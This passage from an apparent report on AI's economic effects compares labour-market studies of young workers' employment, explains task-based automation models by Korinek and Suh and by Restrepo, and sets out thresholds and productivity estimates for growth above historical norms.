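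These data can also be used to test the other half of Amodei's warning, about entry-level white-collar jobs. BLS has no such category, but the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure to AI. A question could be whether employment of people aged 22–25 in the two most exposed groups will be at least 50% lower in May 2030 than in May 2025. Their employment took more than three and a half years to fall by 11%, so it would have to fall much faster to meet that threshold.

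### Adopting firms in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2026) checked whether firms that use AI are causing this kind of decline. Their late-2024 survey received responses from 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, journalists and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of everyone's earnings and hours, so the results don't depend on workers' impressions of how AI had affected their pay.

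Workers who used chatbots saw no measurable change in earnings or hours relative to comparable workers who didn't. The estimates were close to zero and precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 2% by December 2024. Even people who used chatbots daily or reported large time savings saw no measurable change. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

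Exposed occupations in Denmark also employed fewer young people than before, but the decline was no worse at firms that had adopted AI, even at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and provided training and their own AI tools.

AI could still have been responsible. A firm that adopts AI might win customers from a rival, which then stops hiring juniors, so the loss would appear at the firm without AI. The two kinds of firm were also hard to separate, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots at workplaces that did nothing to encourage it. Comparing firms that use AI heavily with firms that use it somewhat less can make a real effect look smaller.

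The bigger limitation is that the data end in 2024. They cover the chatbots of the time but not the agents that can now carry out long tasks alone, so a null result for that period is weak evidence about how AI will affect employment by 2030.

### The whole workforce

The Budget Lab at Yale University has looked for effects of AI across all US workers. In a commentary for Brookings, members of its team explain that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in the most vulnerable occupations should fall. They found that the labour market was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

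The lab updates this work regularly. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab still found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment in its analysis of 14 October 2026. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the arrival of AI either.

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs faster than others. The longer searches fit the weak hiring in the ADP data.

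Estimates of AI's effect on recent graduates depend on which outcome is measured. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the new graduates most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. But *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the unemployment rate nearly two points higher, but this broader rate showed no significant rise either.

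Both results could be right. A law graduate who takes a job in a café isn't unemployed, but earns much less than a paralegal. Fairlie and Wu also looked mainly at recent graduates as a whole, while the Census figures are for those most exposed to AI.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Data end | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young US workers in more and less exposed jobs | June 2026 | 19% shortfall in exposed jobs |
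| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers and firms with and without AI | December 2024 | No effect on earnings or hours above 2% |
| Yale Budget Lab | AI use and jobs across all US workers | 2026 | No clear connection |

Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. In the ADP data, people aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of workers, and just over half of them started out in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers reduces total employment by about 0.6% at most, which is easy to miss in national data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in their sample grew by about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

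The main dispute is whether AI caused the fall in employment among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can point to its timing, its concentration in jobs where AI does tasks for people, and its continued growth long after interest rates peaked. However, Humlum and Vestergaard found that firms using AI did not cut back more than others. Other causes are possible, including remote work. A 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss, suggests that remote work explains much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring, although it explains little in the ADP data.

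It is fairly clear that young Americans have found it harder to get into exposed occupations, at least at larger firms. AI plausibly caused part of the decline, but these studies are consistent with it having caused anywhere from almost none to most of it. The best way to narrow the range would be to repeat the Danish comparison with data from 2026, when firms were using much more capable systems.

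### Goldman Sachs and the next recession

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, thinks most of the disruption is still to come. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Briggs's forecast that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs during the transition to AI, and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. The forecast assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15% in developed economies. In August 2025, Briggs and a colleague had estimated job losses of 6–7%, with a range of 3–14%, using the same productivity assumption.

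Displacing 9% of workers over a decade can raise the unemployment rate by much less than 9 points, depending on how quickly they find new jobs. In June 2026 Briggs put the number displaced at about 15 million over a decade, or 1.5 million a year. If each took three months to find a new job, about 375,000 would be out of work at any time, adding 0.2 points to the unemployment rate. If each took a year, the rate would rise by 0.9 points.

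The effect would be much larger if the job losses came all at once, and Briggs expects many of them to come in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, was stable while the economy grew but fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and didn't return to its earlier level. One common explanation is that firms put off painful reorganisations until falling sales force them to cut costs. If 5 million of the 15 million lost their jobs in one recession year and were all still looking for work at the end of it, they would add 2.9 percentage points to the unemployment rate, on top of the recession's other effects.

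If Briggs is right, low unemployment in 2026 is weak evidence that AI won't displace many people, because there hasn't been a recession to trigger the layoffs. But supporters could use the same argument after every good year to say that the layoffs will come later. A fair test would be to list the occupations exposed to AI now and check their employment after the next recession. Briggs studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted and found that employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each point that national unemployment rose. If a recession added three points, employment in similar occupations should therefore fall by about an extra 12%. If exposed occupations did no worse than others, that would be strong evidence against his view.

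The evidence from past recessions may not apply to AI. It comes mostly from routine jobs, while AI can also do non-routine work. The decline in young workers' employment also grew steadily while the economy was expanding, so firms evidently don't need a recession to hire fewer people, though they may need one to start laying people off.

### The July 2026 letter

On 13 July 2026, economists and AI researchers published a four-sentence letter warning that institutions "must act now" to prepare for AI's effects on the economy. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which also publishes the Canaries dashboard, organised the letter. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), more than 200 people had signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories say that AI "may become radically more powerful" over the next ten years, that this could transform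 the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and that the risks include "large-scale job displacement".

The letter has a time frame but no numbers, and its predictions all use "may" or "could", so no outcome could prove them wrong. Someone who put the chance of mass displacement at 5% could sign it, as could someone who put it at 90%. The number of signatures therefore shows that many experts consider the risk worth preparing for, but not how likely they think it is.

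That is reasonable in a call for action, since people insure their houses without expecting a fire. To turn the letter into a forecast, though, someone would have to ask each signatory for a probability, such as the chance that the share of Americans aged 25–54 with a job will be at least five percentage points lower in July 2036 than in July 2026. A second question, about whether the fall was larger in occupations exposed to AI, would help show whether AI caused it.

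## Economic models of wages and jobs under automation

AI has never been able to do most or all work, so economists use models rather than employment data to study what would happen if it could. The most common is the task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines. The idea goes back to Joseph Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018).

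### Who does each task

In these models, firms give each task to whichever of labour or capital does it more cheaply. Suppose a lawyer costs $40 an hour and reviews two contracts in that time, while a machine costs $60 an hour to rent and reviews four. A review costs $20 from the lawyer and $15 from the machine, so the machine gets the work. In general, capital does a task when

> r / a_K < w / a_L

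where r is the rental price of a machine, w is the wage, and a_K and a_L are the amounts a machine and a worker get done in an hour. Prices matter as well as ability. If the lawyer's wage fell to $28, a review would cost $14 and the lawyer would keep the job.

When machines take over a task, the workers who did it compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down (the displacement effect). The task also becomes cheaper, so the economy produces more and demand for the remaining human tasks rises, which pushes wages up (the productivity effect). If people find new tasks that only humans can do, that also pushes wages up.

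A hypothetical economy with ten tasks shows how these effects combine. Each task always gets a tenth of all spending. Sixty workers do six of the tasks and 40 machines do the other four. Output is $10,000 a day, so a worker earns $100 a day and a machine rents for the same amount. Then someone invents a way for machines to do one of the workers' tasks.

| | Output | Wage | Machine rental | Labour share |
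|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10,000 | $100 | $100 | 60% |
| A machine does the work of 2 people | $10,501 | $88 | $131 | 50% |
| A machine does the work of 20 people | $13,220 | $110 | $165 | 50% |
| 2 people, plus a new human task | $10,718 | $107 | $107 | 60% |
| 2 people, plus 29 more machines | $13,784 | $115 | $100 | 50% |

Workers' share of income falls by a sixth however productive the machine is, so wages rise only if output grows by more than a fifth. In this economy, that requires a machine that can replace at least 7.6 people. A machine that replaces two people is still worth using, because it does a worker's job for $66. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation", which saves firms a little money but costs workers a lot.

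In the fourth row, a new human task replaces one of the tasks machines used to do. This brings the labour share back to 60%, and workers gain even from the mediocre machine. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the US from 1947 to 1987, but appeared at only about half its rate from 1987 to 2017.

The last row shows the long-run outcome if investors build more machines until the rental price returns to $100. The extra machines make workers more valuable, because people still have to do the other five tasks. Korinek and colleagues cite a general version of this result by Caselli and Manning, in which new technology can't lower the average wage if enough capital is available at an unchanged price.

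Capital is scarcer over a few years than over the long run. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario for 2030, AI would raise the average wage by 5.5% if the price of capital stayed the same, but by only about 2% after accounting for a rise in that price. They assume the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in its rental price, and their approximate formula implies the average wage would fall if it grew by less than about 1.3%.

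### Tasks ordered by complexity

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the approach to AGI by splitting work into tiny tasks and ranking them by complexity. Its preferred measure of complexity is the amount of computing a machine needs to do the task. Adding up numbers takes very little, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, even though people find it easy. In the model, automation steadily extends to more complex tasks as computing improves.

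New kinds of work don't help workers in this model, because Korinek and Suh treat them as new combinations of old tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots.

A worker and a unit of capital are equally good at any task that machines can do. Workers earn more than machines only because some tasks still need people. This advantage disappears once the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

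> K / (K + L)

where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. Beyond it, so few tasks still need people that some workers have to compete directly with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns.

We can use Korinek and Suh's formulas to trace how wages and output change as automation advances, given these amounts of capital and labour. The figures below assume that tasks are very hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.2). Wages and output both start at 1.

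| Tasks machines can do | Wage | Output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 82% | 6.8 | 8.2 | 84% |
| 88% | 3.4 | 10.7 | 32% |
| 91% or more | 1.0 | 11.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages over the first 82% of tasks, because machines take over simple tasks and people concentrate on the rest, which the economy can't do without. Wages then fall by 85% while machines take over only another 9% of tasks. Someone who extrapolated from the earlier trend would expect wages to keep rising.

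### The race between automation and capital

The analysis so far assumes a fixed amount of capital. In reality, people save and invest, so the threshold rises as automation advances. Wages then depend on whether automation or the threshold moves faster.

Suppose there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. If the fraction is 5%, the amount of labour available for each remaining task grows by about 5% a year. Workers stay scarce as long as capital grows faster than that. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital can grow by up to 18% a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 gives these long-run results:

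| Human tasks lost to machines each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 5% | 10% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

This is why wages can rise forever if the distribution of complexity has a "thick tail", with a large share of very complex tasks. Better computers then take over only a small part of the remaining work each year, and investment has time to catch up. If the tail is thin, the same improvement in computers takes over much more. The pace of automation therefore depends on both the tail and how quickly computers improve, so in the National Bureau of Economic Research version of the paper, the condition is instead that automation is slow enough.

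Up to 9% a year, faster automation means faster wage growth. Above that, wages grow more slowly than output, so labour's share of income shrinks toward zero. (The paper says it tends to one in this range, but that seems to be a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's own growth rates.)

Korinek and Suh think it plausible that human tasks have a maximum complexity, because the human brain has finite computing power. If there is a maximum, machines eventually reach it. No amount of saving can then keep wages from collapsing, because no tasks remain that only people can do. Wages can also collapse years earlier, when automation crosses the threshold set by the capital available at the time.

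The 18% limit is uncertain because it depends on how much a fully automated economy would produce from each unit of capital, which nobody has observed. Korinek and Suh assume 0.5 units of output a year. At 0.3 units, the limit would be 8%.

### Four simulated futures

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, all starting with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers earning 66% of income. The two AGI dates, 2028 and 2043, come from Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

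| Scenario | Assumption | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Human tasks shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise about as fast as output, at roughly 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

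In the aggressive scenario, the economy starts with 4.6 units of capital per worker, which puts the threshold for a wage collapse at 82% automation. If automation rises steadily from 61% to 100% over five years, it crosses that threshold after 2.7 years, though new investment delays the collapse slightly. The parameters imply that wages end up about 64% below their starting level, even though output eventually grows by 18% a year in both AGI scenarios.

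In the fourth scenario, a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages recover once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again. Year five would be too early to judge, because human work would then appear to have lost its special value for good.

Small changes to the model can reverse its conclusions. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, which receives 10% of income. Capital eventually stops growing, so automation at any pace eventually outpaces it. Even in the business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and workers are no longer scarce after 25. But if AI also automates research and makes everything more productive, wages can start rising again after a collapse.

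People might also refuse to automate some work. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. In one simulation, a government that wants the highest possible wage growth lets the baseline AGI scenario run for 14 years and then slows automation. Wages keep rising, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

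The basic model also treats all workers as identical. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in the most complex task they can do, a shrinking group at the top can earn more and more while everyone else earns no more than it costs to use a machine for the same work. The average wage could then rise while most people's wages fell, so a test of the model should measure median pay as well as the average.

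### Restrepo's economy after AGI

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks where the economy ends up once AI can do all work with some finite amount of computing power ("compute"). He assumes that compute grows without limit.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. The economy can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work also grows or its value rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality, the arts, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

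AI eventually does some of every type of bottleneck work. If only people did one type, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew. An extra hour of that work would then become valuable enough to justify using AI, however much compute it took. People alone might still do some supplementary work.

Before AGI, compute and labour multiply each other's value, because each needs the other. After AGI, they simply add up:

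> Output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace the workers)

Here A is the value of what one unit of compute produces. (Supplementary work that only people do adds another term, which doesn't grow with compute.) A worker who saves 100 units of compute, each worth $0.50 an hour, earns $50 an hour. For an economy with 1,000 such workers, the formula gives:

| Units of compute | Output per hour | Wage | Labour share |
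|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $50 | 50% |
| 1 million | $550,000 | $50 | 9% |
| 10 million | $5.05 million | $50 | 1% |

Nobody's pay falls in this example, but workers get none of the growth. Supplementary work doesn't change that. If replacing a therapist would cost $80 an hour in compute, therapists have to charge less than that to keep their clients from switching to AI. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. In Korinek and Suh's nostalgic jobs, people refuse the machine however little it costs, so the cost of compute doesn't limit wages.

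Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. In the very long run, computers might reach 10⁵⁴, which would make eight billion brains a negligible part of the total. Today, however, those brains have at least 80,000 times as much computing power as all our computers. If the world's compute doubled every year and AI needed as much of it as a brain does, computers would take 16 to 23 years to catch up. This shows that the labour share could take a long time to approach zero even after AGI arrives, though it isn't a forecast, since AI may need far more or far less compute than a brain.

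### Why average wages can still be higher

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before it. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked the old way, they would produce as much per person as people did before AGI. If that were more than they earn in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. But Restrepo assumes that markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, so moving them can't raise output, and average wages must be at least as high as before AGI.

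The argument holds only if compute and labour are the sole scarce resources. If the zone also needed land, it would have to bid for that land against a much richer AGI economy, and wages could fall. Restrepo replies that the combined income from work and land would still rise, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

This result is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two papers measure wages against different baselines. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute. The collapse in Korinek and Suh's model is a fall from the high wages that partial automation had made possible. Even after full automation, wages in their model are no lower than they would be if machines did nothing, as the first and last rows of the earlier table show. Both papers are therefore consistent with AGI leaving people better paid than workers in a world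 without machines, but much worse paid than workers are today.

Thompson and colleagues similarly object that it's unclear whether workers would benefit from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. They also worry that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to change the rules, so that workers no longer receive the full value of what they produce.

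Another objection is to the assumption in Restrepo's model that doubling all work doubles its value to consumers. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things like healthcare, education and entertainment. They may also care about goods whose value depends on having more than others, or enjoy work for its own sake. If demand shifts toward things that people insist on getting from other people, wages could be higher than Restrepo expects.

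Thompson and colleagues base their doubts about the growth of compute partly on ordinary microprocessors, whose yearly performance gains fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–18, although graphics chips kept improving for longer. In language models, better algorithms have more than made up for this slowdown, with gains equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute from 2014 to 2023. If progress in both chips and algorithms slowed, more compute would mean proportionally more spending.

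### What the models predict on the way

The end states are too far away to test, but Restrepo describes two paths to them that would look different. If compute is the constraint, AI can do many tasks before it's cheap enough to use for them. Total wages then rise smoothly, the price of compute falls, and pay in each occupation dips temporarily as AI takes over some of its tasks. If algorithms are the constraint, compute is plentiful, and firms adopt AI for a task as soon as it works. Pay in an occupation can then jump up or down, and it always drops when AI becomes able to do the last task that only those workers could do. The price of compute can also jump up as people find new uses for it.

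Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, because some tasks need far more compute than others. That's plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because either pattern in a single occupation would fit it. For a fair test, researchers would have to specify in advance which constraint applies to which occupation.

Korinek and Suh's scenarios mainly differ in what happens to pay and to the return on capital:

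| | Pay | Return on capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Grows with output | Fairly steady | Falls slightly |
| Either AGI scenario | Stalls and collapses while output speeds up | Roughly triples | Falls sharply |

A falling labour share is weak evidence for any one of these models, because nearly all of them predict it. If output and the return on capital rose while pay fell, that would be much stronger evidence that automation was outpacing investment, because a recession rarely produces that combination.

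It's harder to tell a bout of automation from true AGI, because the early data could look the same. The difference lies in the tasks that machines can't yet do, so the best evidence would come from the tests of paid work described earlier. If AI's failures were spread across many kinds of task and disappeared slowly, that would suggest a long tail of tasks that are hard to automate.

### From low wages to unemployment

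Neither Restrepo's model nor Korinek and Suh's includes unemployment. Pay adjusts until everyone who wants a job has one, so even a 64% fall in wages would not cause unemployment. If these models are right, someone who predicts that AGI will impoverish workers could be correct and still lose a bet on the unemployment rate. A model produces unemployment only if something in it stops wages from adjusting or workers from moving.

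Wages may be slow to fall. Suppose 100 translators earn $40 an hour, and AI reduces demand for their work so that firms would employ all 100 only if the wage fell to $30. If a 10% higher wage means about 5% fewer jobs, firms employ only 87 of them at $40. If half the gap between the actual wage and $30 closes each year, about 7 translators are out of work after one year and 4 after two.

Korinek and colleagues use this rate of adjustment in their 2030 scenarios but acknowledge that economists disagree about the right value. People who keep their jobs rarely take pay cuts, which would suggest that only about a tenth of the gap closes each year. But displaced workers who find new jobs often accept 10–20% less pay. Slower adjustment would mean smaller pay cuts and more unemployment.

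Finding a new job also takes time, especially in a different kind of work. Korinek and colleagues divide jobs into cognitive ones (management, professional, sales and office work), which make up 62% of employment, and all others. In normal times, among unemployed people from cognitive jobs who find work, 19% move outside that group. The share is 28% for sales and office workers but 10% for managers and professionals. In the substantial and extreme scenarios, switching is harder than usual because many people would be looking at the same time for jobs that don't exist yet.

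| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Number of cognitive jobs, compared with mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, builders and nurses' aides become much better paid while nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed. Many of the unemployed would take the better-paid jobs but can't get them quickly. The model may even understate the problem, because it leaves out the possibility that unemployed people spend less, causing further layoffs. It also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could leave fewer jobs to switch to.

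*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) uses a simulation to show that unemployment can rise without layoffs. In the simulation, AI systems apply for jobs alongside people, and firms can hire or dismiss either. When AI costs 70% as much as a person, unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points, through both layoffs and reduced hiring. When AI costs the same as a person, firms dismiss nobody, but unemployment rises by 9.2 points because they hire fewer people. Cheaper AI raises unemployment less here because it lets firms cut prices and expand. This result depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall, so the numbers are not a forecast for any real economy. But the simulation is a good reason to track hiring as well as layoffs, particularly since weak hiring explains the fall in young Americans' employment in jobs exposed to AI.

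When wages adjust slowly and job searches take time, the resulting unemployment is mostly temporary. Unemployment lasts only if pay cannot fall below a fixed floor. If wages fell by 64%, a $40 job would pay about $14, which a $15 minimum wage would prohibit. Some people would then search indefinitely without finding work and count as unemployed.

Benefits, savings or investment income can also put a floor under wages, because people may prefer not to work for very low pay. If they stop looking for work, labor force participation falls instead of unemployment rising. Someone living on a small benefit because no job pays enough would look the same in the employment statistics as someone living comfortably on a share of AI's profits, so a test also has to measure people's total income to tell whether the outcome is disastrous or very good.

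## What growth above historical norms would mean

Whether AI pushes growth above historical norms depends partly on which norm you choose. US output per person, total US output and world output have grown at very different rates in the past, so a growth rate that is ordinary for one can be remarkable for another.

### Which norm

US output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, computers and the internet all arrived during that time without changing the long-run rate. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) suggests that all those inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%. AI could likewise have a large effect without pushing growth above the norm, if growth would otherwise have slowed to 1% and AI kept it at 2%.

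GDP growth also depends on population growth. From 1951 to 1973, US GDP grew by about 4% a year, and population growth accounted for about 1.4 percentage points of that. The US adult population grew by only about 0.4% in the past year. If the whole population grows at that rate, 4% GDP growth would now require output per person to rise about 40% faster than it did from 1951 to 1973. Most official and private forecasters expect much slower GDP growth. Karger and colleagues put the typical baseline forecast at 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

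Growth in world output has accelerated over thousands of years. According to Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), it first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If this acceleration is the norm, another century of 3% growth would fall short of it, and 30% growth would continue it. But a simple curve that fits the data implies infinite output by 2047, so the trend has to break at some point. Davidson gives more weight to the recent steady growth when forecasting the near future, because the recent data are better, and more weight to the long acceleration when forecasting longer periods.

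Suppose US GDP grows by 3% a year for the next 20 years, while the population grows by 0.4%:

| Norm | Growth rate | Is 3% above it? |
|---|---|---|
| US output per person over 150 years | 2% | Yes, at 2.6% per person |
| Typical medium-run forecast for US GDP | 2.0% | Yes |
| US GDP, 1951–1973 | 4% | No |
| World output over 10,000 years | Rising, to about 3% | Depends on other countries |

### From half a point to 30% a year

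The usual thresholds for faster growth range from a lasting rise of half a percentage point to 30% a year.

| Annual growth | Time for output to double | Output after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.9 |
| 10% | 7 years | 11 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | About 700 |

An extra half a point of annual growth makes the economy 13% larger after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, but it's hard to detect. Suppose growth varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of two points. The average over a decade then has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the half-point rise. It would take 64 years for half a point to equal two standard errors.

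Growth of 10% a year would be obvious much sooner. China grew about that fast for three decades, but it was catching up with richer countries and could adopt technology that already existed. No country at the technological frontier has grown that fast for long, so sustained 10% growth in the US would be new.

Nothing close to explosive growth, which Davidson puts at more than 30% a year, has ever happened to the world economy.

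A simple growth rate has a flaw as a test, because an economy can grow very fast while recovering from a disaster. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, therefore require world output, after inflation, to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year:

> Y(this year) > 1.3 × the largest earlier value of Y

If a war cut world output from 100 to 70 and output recovered to 95 the next year, growth that year would be 36%. The recovery wouldn't count as explosive growth, because output would have to exceed 130, which is 30% above its old peak.

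This rule has odd results near the threshold. World output could grow by 29% a year for a decade, becoming almost 13 times as large, without meeting it, but a single extraordinary year would meet it even if growth then stopped. People who care about lasting change could add a second condition, such as output reaching at least four times its old peak within six years.

Erdil and Besiroglu also define output as the figures statistical agencies would produce under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies. The agencies would have to include new products and collect data often enough. That is sensible, because an economy that doubled every few years could change too quickly for an annual survey to track. Under this definition, if the agencies failed to keep up, someone would have to estimate what they should have published.

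### The arithmetic behind modest estimates

Many economists expect AI to add far less than ten points to growth. A common method starts from Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting that gives the productivity gain from a small cost reduction:

> Productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

For example, software makes up about 2% of the US economy. If AI made all of it free, the formula would give a gain of about 2%, however impressive the technology was.

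Daron Acemoglu used this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, break the calculation into four inputs and change three of them:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel's main case | Their full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 18.5–68% |
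| Share of exposed tasks where AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 23–80% |
| Saving on labour costs in those tasks | 27% | 40% | 27–40% |
| Labour's share of the value of exposed work | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| **TFP gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | **0.7–12.4%** |
| **Gain per year** | **0.07 points** | **0.68 points** | **0.07–1.24 points** |

Multiplying the inputs in Acemoglu's column gives 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7%. The small difference from 0.66% is presumably due to rounding. Aghion and Bunel's main case is nearly ten times as large, though none of their inputs is much more than three times his.

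The biggest change is to exposure. Acemoglu's figure comes from the exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues, while the 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. That study measures a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is similar to the share of GDP. With Acemoglu's exposure figure and their other changes, the gain would be only 0.23 points a year.

Acemoglu's estimate that AI is worth using for 23% of exposed tasks comes from research on computer vision at the prices of the time. Aghion and Bunel point out that computing gets cheaper. If its cost falls by 22% a year, about half of the exposed vision tasks would be worth automating within ten years. They think language models could spread faster, but they don't include this in their estimate.

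To estimate cost savings, Acemoglu averaged a 40% gain in a writing experiment and a 14% gain among customer service workers. He left out a 56% gain among programmers because the task was so narrow. Aghion and Bunel include the programmers and use 25% for customer service, the gain reached after a few months, which brings the average to 40%.

I would expect the truth to depend most on exposure and price, since both have changed a great deal since 2024.

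Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect from two earlier technologies. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose from 1.8% to 3.1% a year when factories adopted electricity in the 1920s, and US growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. If AI has a similar effect, it would add 0.8–1.3 percentage points a year. Both technologies succeeded, so they are better evidence of how much AI would add if it succeeds than of how likely it is to succeed. Growth also fell back afterwards, to 1.4% in Europe and 1.0% in the US. By this analogy, AI would raise growth above the norm only temporarily but leave the economy permanently larger.

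Other estimates fall within the same broad range, though they don't all measure the same thing:

| Estimate | What it measures | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | TFP | 0.07 points a year for ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | Level of productivity and GDP | 1.5% higher by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |
| OECD | TFP | 0.3–0.9 points a year for ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel, formula | TFP | 0.68 points a year for ten years |
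| Aghion and Bunel, history | Labour productivity | 0.8–1.3 points a year for ten years |

Karger and colleagues report the Penn Wharton figures, which amount to about 0.15 points a year until 2035 and less after that. The OECD range comes from an abstract by Filippucci, Gal and Schief that the economics blogger himaginary (2025) quotes in *奇跡か伝説か?* ("Miracle or myth?"). The higher OECD range that Karger and colleagues give, 0.4–1.3 points, is for labour productivity in countries with high exposure. Labour productivity can rise faster than TFP because it also rises when workers get more equipment.

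Adding even the highest of these estimates to a 2% baseline would give growth of only about 3.3%. That would be well above average US growth in GDP per person but below GDP growth in 1951–1973.

### Why the formula can't test the claim about AGI

These estimates concern AI that makes existing tasks cheaper, and their figures for the savings come from experiments with early chatbots. They provide little evidence about a system that could do all work.

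Suppose we represent AGI in the formula by assuming that every task is exposed, AI is always worth using and it eliminates the whole labour cost. The result is 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.57, a gain of 57%, or about 4.6% a year over ten years. Explosive growth would make the economy almost 14 times as large in the same period. No possible inputs to the formula can produce that, so a low result isn't evidence against explosive growth. The theorem is also an approximation for small changes, so 57% isn't a good forecast of AGI's effect either.

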